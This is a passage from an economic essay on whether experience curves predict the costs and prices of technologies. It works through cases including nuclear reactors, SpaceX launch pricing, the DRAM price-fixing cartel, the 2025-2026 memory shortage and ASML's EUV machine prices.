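Nuclear power is the standard case of a technology that became more expensive as its builders gained experience. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* covers 91 American and 66 French reactors. American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. For plants under construction at the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the cost before interest rose to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. French costs rose less in those decades. However, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that France's Court of Auditors put the cost of recent French construction at over $10,000 per kilowatt.

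Fitting an experience curve to such a record gives a negative learning rate. A National Academies workshop summary lists the Lockheed TriStar airliner as another example. These cases do not favour the time trend either, because a forecaster who assumed that reactors would get a few per cent cheaper every year would have been just as wrong.

The nuclear cases suggest that the conditions under which an industry builds matter as much as the number of units. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, a summary by the same researchers as the 2025 study, reports that construction costs fell in China, which has 58 reactors in operation and has approved about ten more a year since 2022. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) gives South Korea as another country where learning seems to have lowered costs. One explanation is that costs can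 fall when regulations stay stable and designs are standardised. A reactor with a new design, a new crew and new safety rules is in many ways a first unit, however many reactors have been built worldwide.

Atouife and Jenkins's study of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, is mainly about what to count as the same product. They divide the cost of a project into the stack, where the splitting happens; the supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks; and engineering and construction. Factories mass-produce the stack, so its cost might follow world production. Construction depends on local labour, permits and competition, so its cost might follow only what each region has built. The cost of the supporting equipment could follow either world or regional production.

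Even the stack is hard to forecast with a single curve, because there are two main types with different materials and separate supply chains. Suppose world capacity grows from 4 to 64 gigawatts, which is four doublings, but capacity of one type grows only from 1 to 2 gigawatts. At a learning rate of 20%, a curve shared by both types forecasts a 59% fall in that type's cost, while its own curve forecasts a 20% fall. If trade barriers also stop Chinese and Western makers from learning from each other, there are four curves, but most forecasters draw only one. Atouife and Jenkins find that several of these ways to structure the curves are defensible and lead to widely different costs, so they recommend using more than one.

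When a product's parts fall in cost at different rates, the learning rate of the whole product also changes as production grows, as it does for wind power. If half of a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and the other half never falls, the first doubling cuts the total by 10%. A forecaster who assumes that rate will continue would expect a 65% fall after ten doublings, but the actual fall would be 45%, and it could never exceed 50%. The same problem applies to AI accelerators, whose processors, memory and packaging come from different production lines. It's also unclear how much the experience gained making Google's chips lowers the cost of Nvidia's, even where the same factory makes both.

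### What a curve can forecast without a cause

Defenders of experience curves can accept much of this argument. In their hindcast study, Lafond and colleagues take no position on what causes the regularity. They showed only that their forecast errors fit a true experience curve, and did not check whether a spurious one would have produced the same errors.

A false experience curve can still forecast costs correctly if output keeps growing at its past rate. In Nordhaus's example, the false exponent of 0.2 multiplied by output growth of 5% gives a fall in cost of 1% a year, which is exactly right until output growth changes. The table shows three products whose cumulative production grew by 5% a year while their cost fell by 1% a year. They differ only in what caused the fall. The last column attributes it equally to production and other causes, which is close to the wartime result.

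| Growth of cumulative production from now on | Cost falls each year if only time matters | If only production matters | If each accounts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as before | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 15% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The top row applies to a cloud company that wants to know what chips will cost in three years if the industry keeps growing as it has. The company doesn't need to know why costs fall. The middle row applies to a government that wants to know whether a purchasing programme would make domestic chips cheaper, and to a forecaster who assumes that spending on AI lowers the cost of chips, which then leads to more spending. The bottom row applies to an investor who wonders whether chips would keep getting cheaper after a collapse in AI spending. The answers differ by a factor of three in one case and five in the other.

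The defenders' reply has a weakness, however, because a forecaster who takes no view on causes cannot tell which past conditions must continue for the forecast to hold, or which warning signs to watch for. If research budgets drive costs down, as the chemical company's records suggest, then steady production is not a reason to expect further declines when those budgets are shrinking.

### What would settle the dispute

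The most useful evidence would come from products whose output suddenly slumped for outside reasons, such as a trade ban or the end of a subsidy. If only time matters, cost should keep falling at the old rate, but if production matters, cost should fall more slowly as cumulative production grows more slowly. Booms are also useful, but they usually bring new factories and research money at the same time, so it is hard to tell what lowered costs. These comparisons have to use the cost of making a unit, not its price.

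Separating the effects of production and research would require company records like those that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen used, with dated research budgets and internal sales forecasts as well as output figures. The most useful cases would be those where actual sales differed from the forecasts. If a company invested in process research for a product that then failed to sell, and its unit cost fell anyway, research would explain the fall. If unit cost fell during a surge in sales that managers had expected to be short, and so had not prepared for, production would explain it. For AI chips, the records would also have to follow each component through several generations of design, and the companies that hold those figures rarely publish them.

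## The case that prices stop following costs when there are few sellers

Most experience curves track prices, which follow costs only while gross margins hold steady, and a seller with few rivals can change its margin substantially. People who stress this point accept that costs fall, whether because of accumulated production or the passage of time, but doubt that buyers can count on getting the savings. Their oldest evidence comes from the consultants who promoted the experience curve.

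### The price umbrella and the shakeout

The semiconductor prices that BCG studied in 1966 followed two patterns. Some fell steadily by about 25% per doubling. Others, as Henderson recalled in 1973, stayed at the same dollar figure for long periods and then began a steep, lasting decline. In 1974 BCG added gas ranges and the plastic PVC as examples of this second pattern. The firm thought that most new or fast-growing products in the US went through it, whereas almost all Japanese prices fell in step with costs.

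In BCG's explanation, a market leader holds its price while its cost falls, and the widening margin draws in competitors. They start with higher costs, but they grow faster than the leader, so their costs also fall faster. Eventually the price falls sharply. BCG named three usual triggers: a newcomer willing to accept a modest margin, newcomers who together take all of the market's growth from the leader, or a recession that leaves the industry with too much capacity.

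A 2000 book by the International Energy Agency (IEA) describes BCG's full price cycle and gives typical slopes. The pioneer first sells below cost to create a market. In the "price umbrella" phase that follows, the leader's high price lets less efficient newcomers survive, and prices fall by 10% or less per doubling of cumulative production. Prices then fall by about 40% per doubling in the shakeout, and at the same rate as cost afterwards. The table shows a product whose cost falls by 20% per doubling throughout.

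| Point in the cycle | Cost | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella begins | $80 | $100 | 20% |
| After three doublings under the umbrella | $41 | $73 | 44% |
| After one doubling of shakeout | $33 | $44 | 25% |
| After two doublings of shakeout | $26 | $26 | 0% |

Fitting a curve to these prices would give a learning rate of 10% or 40%, depending on the years chosen, while the learning rate for cost is 20%. The shakeout also has to end within two doublings, because after that sellers would lose money on every unit.

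The IEA finds this shape in solar module prices between 1976 and 1996, when the learning rate went from 16% to 47% to 21%, and in Brazilian ethanol prices, where it went from 10% to 53% to 22%. Neither series includes cost figures, so we can't tell from them why prices bent. The ethanol shakeout began as oil prices fell, which could have lowered ethanol prices regardless of producers' margins. The IEA warns that a bend in the price curve gives no information about the cost curve, but says the average learning rate over a whole cycle does. For ethanol, that average was 20%.

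### How much of a saving reaches the buyer

Pass-through is the share of a fall in the seller's cost that reaches the buyer as a lower price. It depends on how buyers respond to price and on whether the seller can produce more. The $24,000 chip that costs $6,000 to make shows how much pass-through can vary. Suppose the cost of making it falls by 20%, to $4,800.

The first case is a monopolist whose buyers have a constant price elasticity of demand, meaning that each 1% rise in price reduces unit sales by ε%, whatever the price. The most profitable gross margin is then 1 ÷ ε. *Cost pass-through* (2014), which RBB Economics wrote for the UK's competition authority, uses this standard result to show that pass-through can exceed 100%. A margin of 75% corresponds to an ε of 1.33. Because ε is constant, the margin stays at 75% and the price falls by the full 20%, to $19,200. The buyer saves $4,800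 although the seller's cost fell by only $1,200, and the price curve has the same slope as the cost curve.

With straight-line demand, each dollar off the price brings in the same number of extra buyers. If A is the price at which nobody buys and c is the unit cost, the monopolist's best price is

price = (A + c) ÷ 2.

With A at $42,000 and c at $6,000, the starting price is again $24,000. When the cost falls by $1,200, the price falls by half as much, or 2.5%, to $23,400. Even if the chip cost nothing to make, the price would be $21,000. As the price falls, buyers react less in percentage terms, so the monopolist gains less from each further cut.

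If the seller's factories are full, it passes on nothing. It cannot make another chip, so a lower price would bring in no extra sales. The price stays where demand equals the available supply, at $24,000 in this case, and the $1,200 saving becomes capacity rent, the extra a seller earns above cost because supply cannot meet demand at a lower price. This doesn't require a monopoly. RBB Economics gives the formula for a market with many competing sellers:

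pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply).

When supply cannot respond to price at all, pass-through is zero, so a change in cost does not change the price. The number of sellers matters because a few large ones can decide how quickly capacity grows, or jointly limit output, as memory-chip makers did in a price-fixing cartel.

Measurements from everyday markets match none of these three cases exactly. *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks* (Sangani, 2023) studied petrol stations in Perth, Australia, and elsewhere, along with several food products. When the wholesale cost rose by a dollar per unit, the retail price eventually rose by about a dollar, so sellers kept roughly the same margin in dollars rather than in per cent. A chip maker that behaved this way would cut its price to $22,800, a fall of 5%.

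| What governs the price | New price | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity | $19,200 | 20% |
| Fixed margin in dollars | $22,800 | 5% |
| Straight-line demand | $23,400 | 2.5% |
| Full capacity | $24,000 | none |

So having only one seller does not settle whether prices follow costs. Theory usually predicts that sellers pass on more of an industry-wide cost change when competition is stronger, but RBB Economics notes that some shapes of demand reverse this, and it found few studies that measure the effect of market structure. Sangani's evidence also comes from commodity costs, which rise and fall for every seller at once, whereas much of what a company learns may stay inside it. RBB Economics reports that sellers typically pass on less of a saving that is theirs alone, and none of it under perfect competition, because the market price then depends on everyone else's costs.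 A leader whose costs fall while its rivals' costs do not can keep charging slightly less than they do.

Savings also shrink at each step of a supply chain if each seller keeps part of them. If a chip factory, a chip designer and a cloud provider each passed on half of every dollar saved, an AI lab would receive 12.5 cents of each dollar the factory saved.

### A change of level and a change of slope

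The effect on a forecast depends on whether the margin changes once or keeps changing. Price is twice cost at a gross margin of 50% and four times cost at 75%, so a rise from 50% to 75% doubles the price relative to cost. If cost falls by 30% a year, it halves in about two years, so the wider margin offsets about two years of cost declines. If the margin then stays at 75%, the price falls by 30% a year again, but remains twice what it would have been at a 50% margin.

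A margin that keeps widening changes the slope of the price curve. If cost falls 30% a year and price falls only 15%, the ratio of price to cost must grow by about 21% a year. In the table, each product starts at a price of 100 and a margin of 50%.

| Price after | Margin stays at 50% | Margin rises to 75% in the first two years | Margin widens every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49 | 98 | 72 |
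| 4 years | 24 | 48 | 52 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 5.6 | 20 |

The one-time rise makes a forecast too low by a factor of two at every horizon. The widening margin makes it too low by a factor of seven after ten years, when the seller's margin is 93%. Such a margin is possible when the demand curve is a straight line, because the price then approaches a floor as cost approaches zero. BCG thought such margins could not last in practice because they would attract competitors.

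A lasting shortage also changes the slope. While factories are full, the price depends on how fast demand grows compared with capacity, not on cost. If both grow at the same rate, the price stays flat until the shortage ends. When capacity catches up, the price falls quickly towards cost plus an ordinary margin, which looks like BCG's shakeout on a chart.

In a short price record, a one-time rise in margins is easy to confuse with a slowdown in cost declines. Over the four years in which the margin rose once, the price fell by an average of 17% a year, and a forecaster who knew nothing about margins would conclude that progress had slowed from 30%. Over ten years, the same rise reduces the average only to 25%. Forecasts based on Nvidia's prices face this problem because its margins rose steeply in the AI boom.

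### Selling below cost in order to learn

Learning can also push prices below cost. When a seller's costs fall with production, each unit sold today makes every later unit cheaper to produce, so the sale is worth more than the money it brings in. In *The Learning Curve and Competition*, Spence (1981) worked out that a company that cares equally about present and future profit should set its price as though its cost had already fallen to that of the last unit it will ever make.

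In the earlier example, a product's unit cost falls from $1,000 to $262 over the first 64 units and averages about $374. A seller who expects to sell 64 units can charge a flat $450 from the start, lose money on the first 11, and finish with a profit of nearly $5,000. A curve fitted to the price would show no learning, although unit cost fell by 74%. The flat price resembles BCG's umbrella, except that the seller starts below cost and recovers the early losses from the wide margins at the end.

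Competition strengthens this motive to price low. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two sellers competing for one buyer at a time. Each sale lowers the winner's future costs and keeps the loser from gaining the same experience, so both may have reason to bid very low.

The best-known test comes from wide-body airliners, which Boeing, Airbus and, for a time, Lockheed built. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, describe the economist C. Lanier Benkard's study of the industry. Benkard estimated how labour per aircraft fell with experience, allowing for experience that fades when production slows, and separately estimated what airlines would pay. He then calculated what profit-seeking manufacturers would charge. The predicted prices were up to 50% below cost when an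 aircraft was new, and lower still when its rivals had more experience. This matched the margins that Lockheed earned. The match is good evidence for the model because Benkard had not used the manufacturers' own output decisions to estimate it.

A forecaster who uses a launch price set at half of cost as the first point on an experience curve starts the curve a factor of two too low. Later prices may barely fall, or may even rise, while the maker learns quickly. That pattern may have nothing to do with scarcity or the number of sellers.

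### Falcon 9

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is the clearest recent case of a price that did not follow its expected cost. The number of US orbital launches has grown about tenfold over the past 15 years, and Falcon 9 has made about three-quarters of them. *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets* (Rao, 2026) applied an experience curve to these flights with a learning rate of 15%, the default in NASA's cost handbook. This implies that the real cost of a launch fell by about 70% between 2012 and 2026, which at that rate takes between seven and eight doublings of cumulative flights.

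SpaceX's advertised launch price rose from $54 million in 2012 to $62 million in 2019 and $74 million in 2026, though after inflation it fell by less than 6%. If SpaceX had kept a constant margin and cut the price in line with the calculated cost, the price would now be about $16 million in 2012 dollars instead of about $51 million. A curve fitted to the advertised price would show a learning rate below 1%.

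Rao attributes this to SpaceX being its own largest customer. About three-fifths of Falcon 9 flights carry satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Starlink cannot use a launch that SpaceX sells to an outsider, so SpaceX will sell one only if the price at least matches the profit it would give up.

The model has two launch companies. One owns a satellite network and has a limited number of launches. Its rival has no such limit but higher or equal costs, and supplies whatever demand is left over. Because the rival faces no competition for those remaining customers, it charges them a monopoly price, and that becomes the market price:

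price = (a + K − m + b × rival's cost) ÷ 2b

Here a is the number of launches other customers would want at a price of zero, b is how many fewer they would want for each unit increase in price, K is the number an independent satellite network buys, and m is the number the integrated company sells to outsiders. The integrated company's own launch cost does not appear in the formula and does not affect m. The company divides its launches between its own satellites and outside customers by comparing what the last launch would earn in each use, and the launch cost cancels out because it is the same for both.

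In Rao's illustrative example, which uses arbitrary units, the price is 6.06. It would be 4.39 if the launcher and the satellite network were separate companies. If the integrated launcher's cost then falls by 70%, from 1 to 0.3, the price stays at 6.06 and the capacity rent on each launch rises from 4.33 to 5.03.

The result that buyers receive none of a cost saving depends on a fixed number of launches. In an appendix, Rao lets the company choose its capacity. The company then adds launch slots until another one would cost as much as the rent it would earn, and it reaches that point while launches are still scarce. When flights become cheaper, it builds somewhat more capacity, which lowers the price. With the appendix's illustrative figures, a fall in launch cost from 1 to 0.3 lowers the market price from 5.47 to 5.28. Buyers receive about 27% of the saving on each launch, but the price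 falls by only about 3.5%.

The weak point in this estimate is the 70% fall in cost, which Rao calculated from an assumed learning rate and did not observe. At a learning rate of 5%, the same flights would have cut the cost by about a third. That would still leave a large gap between cost and price, but the size of the gap depends on a learning rate that nobody outside SpaceX can check. Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, conclude that SpaceX's 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing leaves the cost structure of its launch business unresolved. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026), the launch business took in about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money. That loss is hard to reconcile with huge margins on each flight, but the accounts are a poor guide to those margins. Live in the Future, a small website, quotes the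 prospectus as stating that Starlink launches bring the launch business no revenue and that SpaceX adds their cost to the value of the satellites.

Timing is also a problem for Rao's mechanism. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in large numbers only in 2019, and by then the advertised price had already gone up by $8 million. Something else must have kept the price from falling in the earlier years. SpaceX may have had no reason to go far below its more expensive rivals, or it may have set the early price low to win customers. Advertised prices also leave out government missions, multi-launch contracts and shared rides, so some buyers may have paid much less or much more.

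### Whether high margins bring in rivals

Defenders of experience curves can reply that wide margins attract competitors, who push prices back towards cost. BCG's own cycle works this way, and in Rao's model capacity rent makes it more profitable for a new launch company to enter. How far the price falls depends on how much the entrant can supply. In Rao's illustrative case, an entrant with 2 launches to sell, against the incumbent's 12, sells them all at the going rate and lowers the price by about 7%. An entrant with lower costs than the existing rival and no limit on its launches would push the price down to that rival's cost, a fall of two-thirds.

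Learning can keep such entrants out, because a newcomer starts with high costs while the incumbent has already paid for its experience. *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1997) shows that this can happen even when many small companies compete and none can influence the price. Mature companies earn high margins that repay their early losses, and if each company's costs rise steeply enough as it expands, nobody can profitably enter after the industry starts. Benkard's airliner model likewise treats experience as a barrier to entry, in addition to the cost of developing an aircraft. In Rao's model, the integrated company also deters new satellite networks, which are the customers a new launch company would need to grow.

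A forecaster who relies on new entrants to push prices down should therefore look for suppliers that deliver in volume, because a rival that sells a small output at the leader's price only takes part of the excess profit. If entry is working, the leader's gross margin should shrink and prices should fall faster than costs for a while. Total capacity should also be growing, because a slump in demand can squeeze margins too, and prices may recover once it ends. For Falcon 9, the sign would be a real fall in the advertised price as rival rockets fly more often. Between 2024 and 2026, SpaceX raised that price from $69.75 million to $74 million.

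## Memory chips: a cartel, a slowdown and a shortage

DRAM, the working memory of computers, is the best long test of whether a price keeps falling as the number of sellers shrinks. Its price per gigabyte dropped steeply for decades, while the number of significant makers fell from about 20 to three or four. Eleven makers took part in a price-fixing cartel that led to criminal cases. DRAM also matters directly for AI, because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside an AI processor is a stack of DRAM chips.

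### How memory became cheap

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two price records. In the record collected by the computer scientist John McCallum, the price after inflation fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018. In the other, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, it fell by about 33% a year between 1991 and 2019. At those rates, the price falls tenfold in five to six years. After 2010 the declines slowed to 15% and 12% a year, so a tenfold fall would take 14 to 19 years. The two records may share some data, and neither measures cost. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends McCallum's record, describes the prices in it as the cheapest retail listings, so large buyers' contract prices may differ.

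A DRAM plant makes many chips on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and some of them come out defective. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work. If a $5,000 wafer holds 1,000 chips and 400 of them work, each good chip costs $12.50. If engineers then remove enough causes of defects for 800 to work, each costs $6.25. Makers bring out a new generation of chips every two to three years, and the learning starts again. *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat, 2016) cites a 1994 estimate by the economists Irwin and Klenow that DRAM has a learning rate of about 20%, with a range of 10% to 27%.

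A learning rate of 20% would lower the price by 35% a year only if cumulative output doubled almost twice a year. Much of the fall seems to have come from density, as each new generation stored more data on the same area of silicon. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) estimate in *Memory Mania*, a SemiAnalysis analysis, that density rose about a hundredfold per decade at its fastest. If a wafer always cost the same to process, that would cut the cost of storing a bit by 37% a year, close to the recorded fall in price. The match is only rough, because memory plants have become more expensive.

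### The cartel of 1999 to 2002

Asmat, an economist at the US Department of Justice, reconstructs the cartel from trial records. The chip makers had too much capacity, so they began talking to one another and cooperated to raise prices from at least the second quarter of 1999 until early 2001. In April 2001 they switched to competing on price, hoping to drive the South Korean maker Hynix (now SK Hynix) out of the market. State-owned banks rescued Hynix, and the makers went back to fixing prices until the Department of Justice issued a subpoena in June 2002. Their sales staff shared the prices they were quoting to large customers, and senior executives met to discuss production cuts.

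Memory prices move for many reasons, so a price rise alone does not show that a cartel worked. Asmat therefore compared the output of the 11 members with that of makers outside the agreement. If members hold back output, outsiders can sell more at the higher price and should gain market share. Asmat subtracted the outsiders' average change in output from the members', which removes influences common to both groups. Asmat also controlled for PC sales, each maker's accumulated output and the shift of production to newer chips. Before the cartel, the two groups' output trends did not differ significantly.

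The cartel covered three generations of chip at once, named after their capacity in megabits (Mb).

| Chip | Members' average share, 1998–2002 | Price during the cartel | Members' output relative to outsiders' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16Mb (oldest) | 76% | Rose by up to 25% | 46% lower |
| 64Mb | 90% | Fell | No clear difference |
| 128Mb (newest) | 97% | Fell | No clear difference |

The 46% overstates the members' cut because it includes the outsiders' expansion. Assuming that members cut output by 23% and outsiders raised theirs by 23%, Asmat estimates that total output of the 16Mb chip fell by 3.1% to 24.6%. An expert for the companies suing the cartel, who had the makers' confidential cost data, estimated that the whole industry's output fell by 0.8% to 13.6%. Both ranges are wide, partly because the cartel was active for only ten quarters.

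Asmat uses learning to explain why collusion was harder on the newer chips, even though the members' larger share of that market should have made it easier. A member that secretly breaks the agreement by selling more benefits from the extra sales immediately. On a new chip, it also gains experience that lowers its costs for years. On an old chip, engineers have already removed most of the defects, so cheating brings little beyond the extra sales. Members therefore need more patience to stick to an agreement on a new chip.

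Asmat looked for signs of cheating in makers' sales rankings. Makers that enter a chip generation early usually stay near the top. The correlation between order of entry and later sales rank was between 0.65 and 0.83 for five of six generations, but 0.43 for the 128Mb chip, as one would expect if some members had broken the agreement and overtaken others. The members might also have raced to cut costs to keep outsiders from establishing themselves. The outsiders had only 3% of the 128Mb market, so they are a weak comparison for that chip.

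One maker's plea agreement describes deals "to limit the rate of price declines", so a cartel on a steep curve can succeed even while prices fall. But the cartel had little effect on the long-run price record. When prices normally fall 35% a year, a 25% rise undoes about six months of price declines, and the large effect was limited to one ageing chip.

### The density slowdown

The later slowdown has a physical cause. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only about doubled in the past decade. Each memory cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor. To fit more cells on a chip, makers built the capacitors taller and narrower, and they are now close to 100 times as tall as they are wide. Each holds only tens of thousands of electrons, so the signal is hard to distinguish from noise, and every further shrink raises costs.

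If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, doubling density in a decade lowers the cost per bit by only 7% a year, compared with 37% a year at the fastest pace. This limit would apply even with 20 sellers. Retail prices fell faster than 7% a year after 2010, partly because 2010 was the peak of a price surge and perhaps also because makers found other savings.

The number of sellers was shrinking over the same period, so prices alone cannot show how much of the slowdown came from weaker competition and how much from the physical difficulty of improving the chips. Density is better evidence because sellers' profit margins do not affect it. The cartel cannot have caused the slowdown, because it ended about eight years before the slowdown appears in the price records. Patel and colleagues point out that the slowdown has made prices depend more on how many plants the makers build.

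### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

DRAM makers' revenue shows how large the recent price rise is. The table uses figures from the market research firm TrendForce, as reported in DRAMeXchange's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Three of the five amounts are calculated from the published growth rates.

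| Quarter | DRAM revenue worldwide |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | about $41 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $54 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | about $97 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | about $155 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $193 billion |

Memory revenue rose to 4.7 times its level of a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold in a year. One gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of PC memory, reached $27.50 in October 2026 after 19 straight monthly increases (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). In late November, US shoppers paid an average of about $675 for 32 gigabytes of the newer DDR5, or $21 per gigabyte (Pritchard 2026, *RAM Prices in 2027*).

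AI caused much of this. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to a Micron executive whom Rojas cites. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, reports that HBM took 2% of memory makers' wafers in 2023 and should reach 20% by the end of 2026. With the same total number of wafers, ordinary DRAM would have lost 18% of its share. Three years of density gains at the recent pace would let each wafer hold about 23% more data, just enough to make up the loss but not to meet growing demand. At the peak pace, density would have risen fourfold and easily covered the loss. The density slowdown therefore made the industry much more vulnerable to a surge in AI demand.

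Large cloud companies kept buying as prices rose. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that DRAM and flash memory, which stores data permanently, would take 47% of these companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Memory makers have little spare capacity, so most of the price increase goes to them as capacity rent.

Three companies collect most DRAM revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 Samsung had 39%, SK Hynix 25% and Micron about 23%. The Internet Governance Project gives margins of 20 to 30% on ordinary DRAM and at least 70% on HBM, but cites no source. The range for ordinary DRAM cannot be right for late 2026, because a 4.5-fold price rise at unchanged cost would turn a 25% margin into 83%. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* projects that the three makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Their DRAM sales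 would total about $2 trillion over three years at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

### Collusion or ordinary scarcity?

Seventeen consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in June 2026, accusing them of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, allowed the case to proceed on November 14. The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove their claims. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) reports that US law lets rivals in a concentrated market copy one another's decisions as long as they do not agree to do so, and that federal courts had twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts.

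Wise did not find the move into HBM suspicious in itself, because the complaint accepts that HBM was more profitable when the shift began. Other allegations counted for more:

- all three makers failed to expand ordinary DRAM output despite record prices;
- they decided to stop making DDR4 within the same quarter;
- they began asking customers nearly identical screening questions in January 2026.

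Recent prices make the lack of expansion harder to explain. DDR4 at $27.50 per gigabyte works out to $3.44 per gigabit. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4, the newest generation of AI memory, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabit, so a wafer of ordinary memory may now earn more than a wafer of HBM. But a maker can have innocent reasons not to make more ordinary memory. It may have promised its HBM output under long-term contracts, and a new plant takes years to build and could open as prices collapse.

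The Internet Governance Project blames US policy instead. The Department of Defense listed the Chinese maker CXMT as a military company in January 2025. Private companies can still buy its chips, but many avoid them for fear of tighter rules later. The group argues that the shortage would end almost overnight if Apple could safely sign a large contract with CXMT. That seems too strong, because Chinese companies face high prices too. Some were putting off purchases in early December because memory cost too much, according to the Korean newspaper 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026).

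### Testing the long trend

The Internet Governance Project estimates that DRAM prices rose roughly 700% between 2022 and 2026, so an accurate forecast at the start of 2023 would have had to predict prices about eight times their 2022 level.

| | Price in 2026 (2022 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Forecast from the long trend, a fall of 35% a year | 18 |
| Forecast from the trend since 2010, a fall of 13.5% a year | 56 |
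| Actual | about 800 |

The long trend gave a price about 45 times too low. Slower technical progress accounts for a factor of about three, the gap between the two forecasts, and the shortage for the remaining factor of 14. The cartel had ended two decades earlier and did not contribute to the error. With their noise figure for DRAM and a record of ten yearly changes, Lafond and colleagues' error formula gives a 95% band around the slower trend with an upper limit of about 460. Even a forecaster who allowed for DRAM's unusually wide swings would have underestimated the price.

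The 700% figure is weak evidence because the Internet Governance Project gives no source for it, and the figure resembles the 697% rise over 18 months that the lawsuit alleges. But even if the price had risen only fourfold, the forecast from the slower trend would still have been seven times too low. The revenue figures also imply that a forecast made in the third quarter of 2025 from the trend since 2010 would have been about five times too low a year later.

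A forecast made in 2020 would have been no more accurate. The long trend would have predicted $27.50 per gigabyte in October 2026 only if the 2020 price had been about $450, and the slower trend only if it had been about $70. An eightfold rise since 2022 implies a price of only about $3.40 that year. Even from $70, the price would have had to fall 95% in two years, a far larger drop than in the crash of the mid-1990s.

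### How long price surges last

Earlier surges usually peaked and turned into slumps within one or two years, according to Patel and colleagues. High profits led makers to build plants, and the new supply arrived as demand was cooling.

| Surge | Main source of demand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Windows PCs | Prices fell by more than 60% as new plants opened |
| 2009–2010 | Smartphones and cloud computing | One chip's contract price fell 46% by November 2010 |
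| 2017–2018 | Servers | Makers had oversupplied the market by 2019 |
| 2020–2021 | Pandemic demand for electronics | Prices peaked in 2021 |

The current surge began around April 2025 and is already near the upper end of that range. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to a further rise of 8 to 31% in ordinary DRAM prices during 2027, and it expects prices to fall in 2028. That would make this surge longer than any of the four earlier ones. The main reason to expect this is a shortage of plants. The consultancy Deloitte, which Rojas cites, expects no meaningful new capacity before 2029 or 2030.

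There are already signs of weaker demand. In mid-November, sellers on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price without a long-term contract, were cutting prices to clear their stocks, but buyers held off, expecting further cuts (서, 2026, *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*). Contract prices can keep rising for a while even when spot prices fall.

Farmer and Lafond's method starts each forecast from the latest price, so in late 2026 it would treat the shortage price of DRAM as permanent, although past surges partly reversed. But prices may not return to the old trend. A fall of 60%, like the one in the 1990s, would still leave memory more than three times as expensive as in 2022, and more than seven times as expensive as the slower trend implies for 2028.

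## Lithography machines and patented drugs: what happens with one seller

Memory chips have three large makers, but only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and a patent makes a drug company the only seller of its drug for a limited number of years. If prices diverge from costs when there are few sellers, the gap should be widest for EUV machines and patented drugs.

### The price of an EUV machine

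A lithography machine projects light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The chip factory repeats this for every layer of the chip. The narrowest line the machine can print is

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how widely the optics gather light and k covers everything else about the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best of the older machines. ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. Its newest type, called High-NA, has an aperture of 0.55, so it can print lines 40% narrower and fit up to 2.8 times as many features into the same area.

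The average price of an EUV machine can be calculated from ASML's annual reports, which give its yearly EUV revenue and the number of machines sold. For 2025, ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 machines, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the revenue at €11.6 billion, 39% more than in 2024, so the average price was about €242 million.

| Year | EUV machines sold | Average price | Gross margin of the whole company |
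|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | €108 million | 44.7% |
| 2021 | 42 | €150 million | 52.7% |
| 2023 | 53 | €172 million | 51.3% |
| 2024 | 44 | €190 million | 51.3% |
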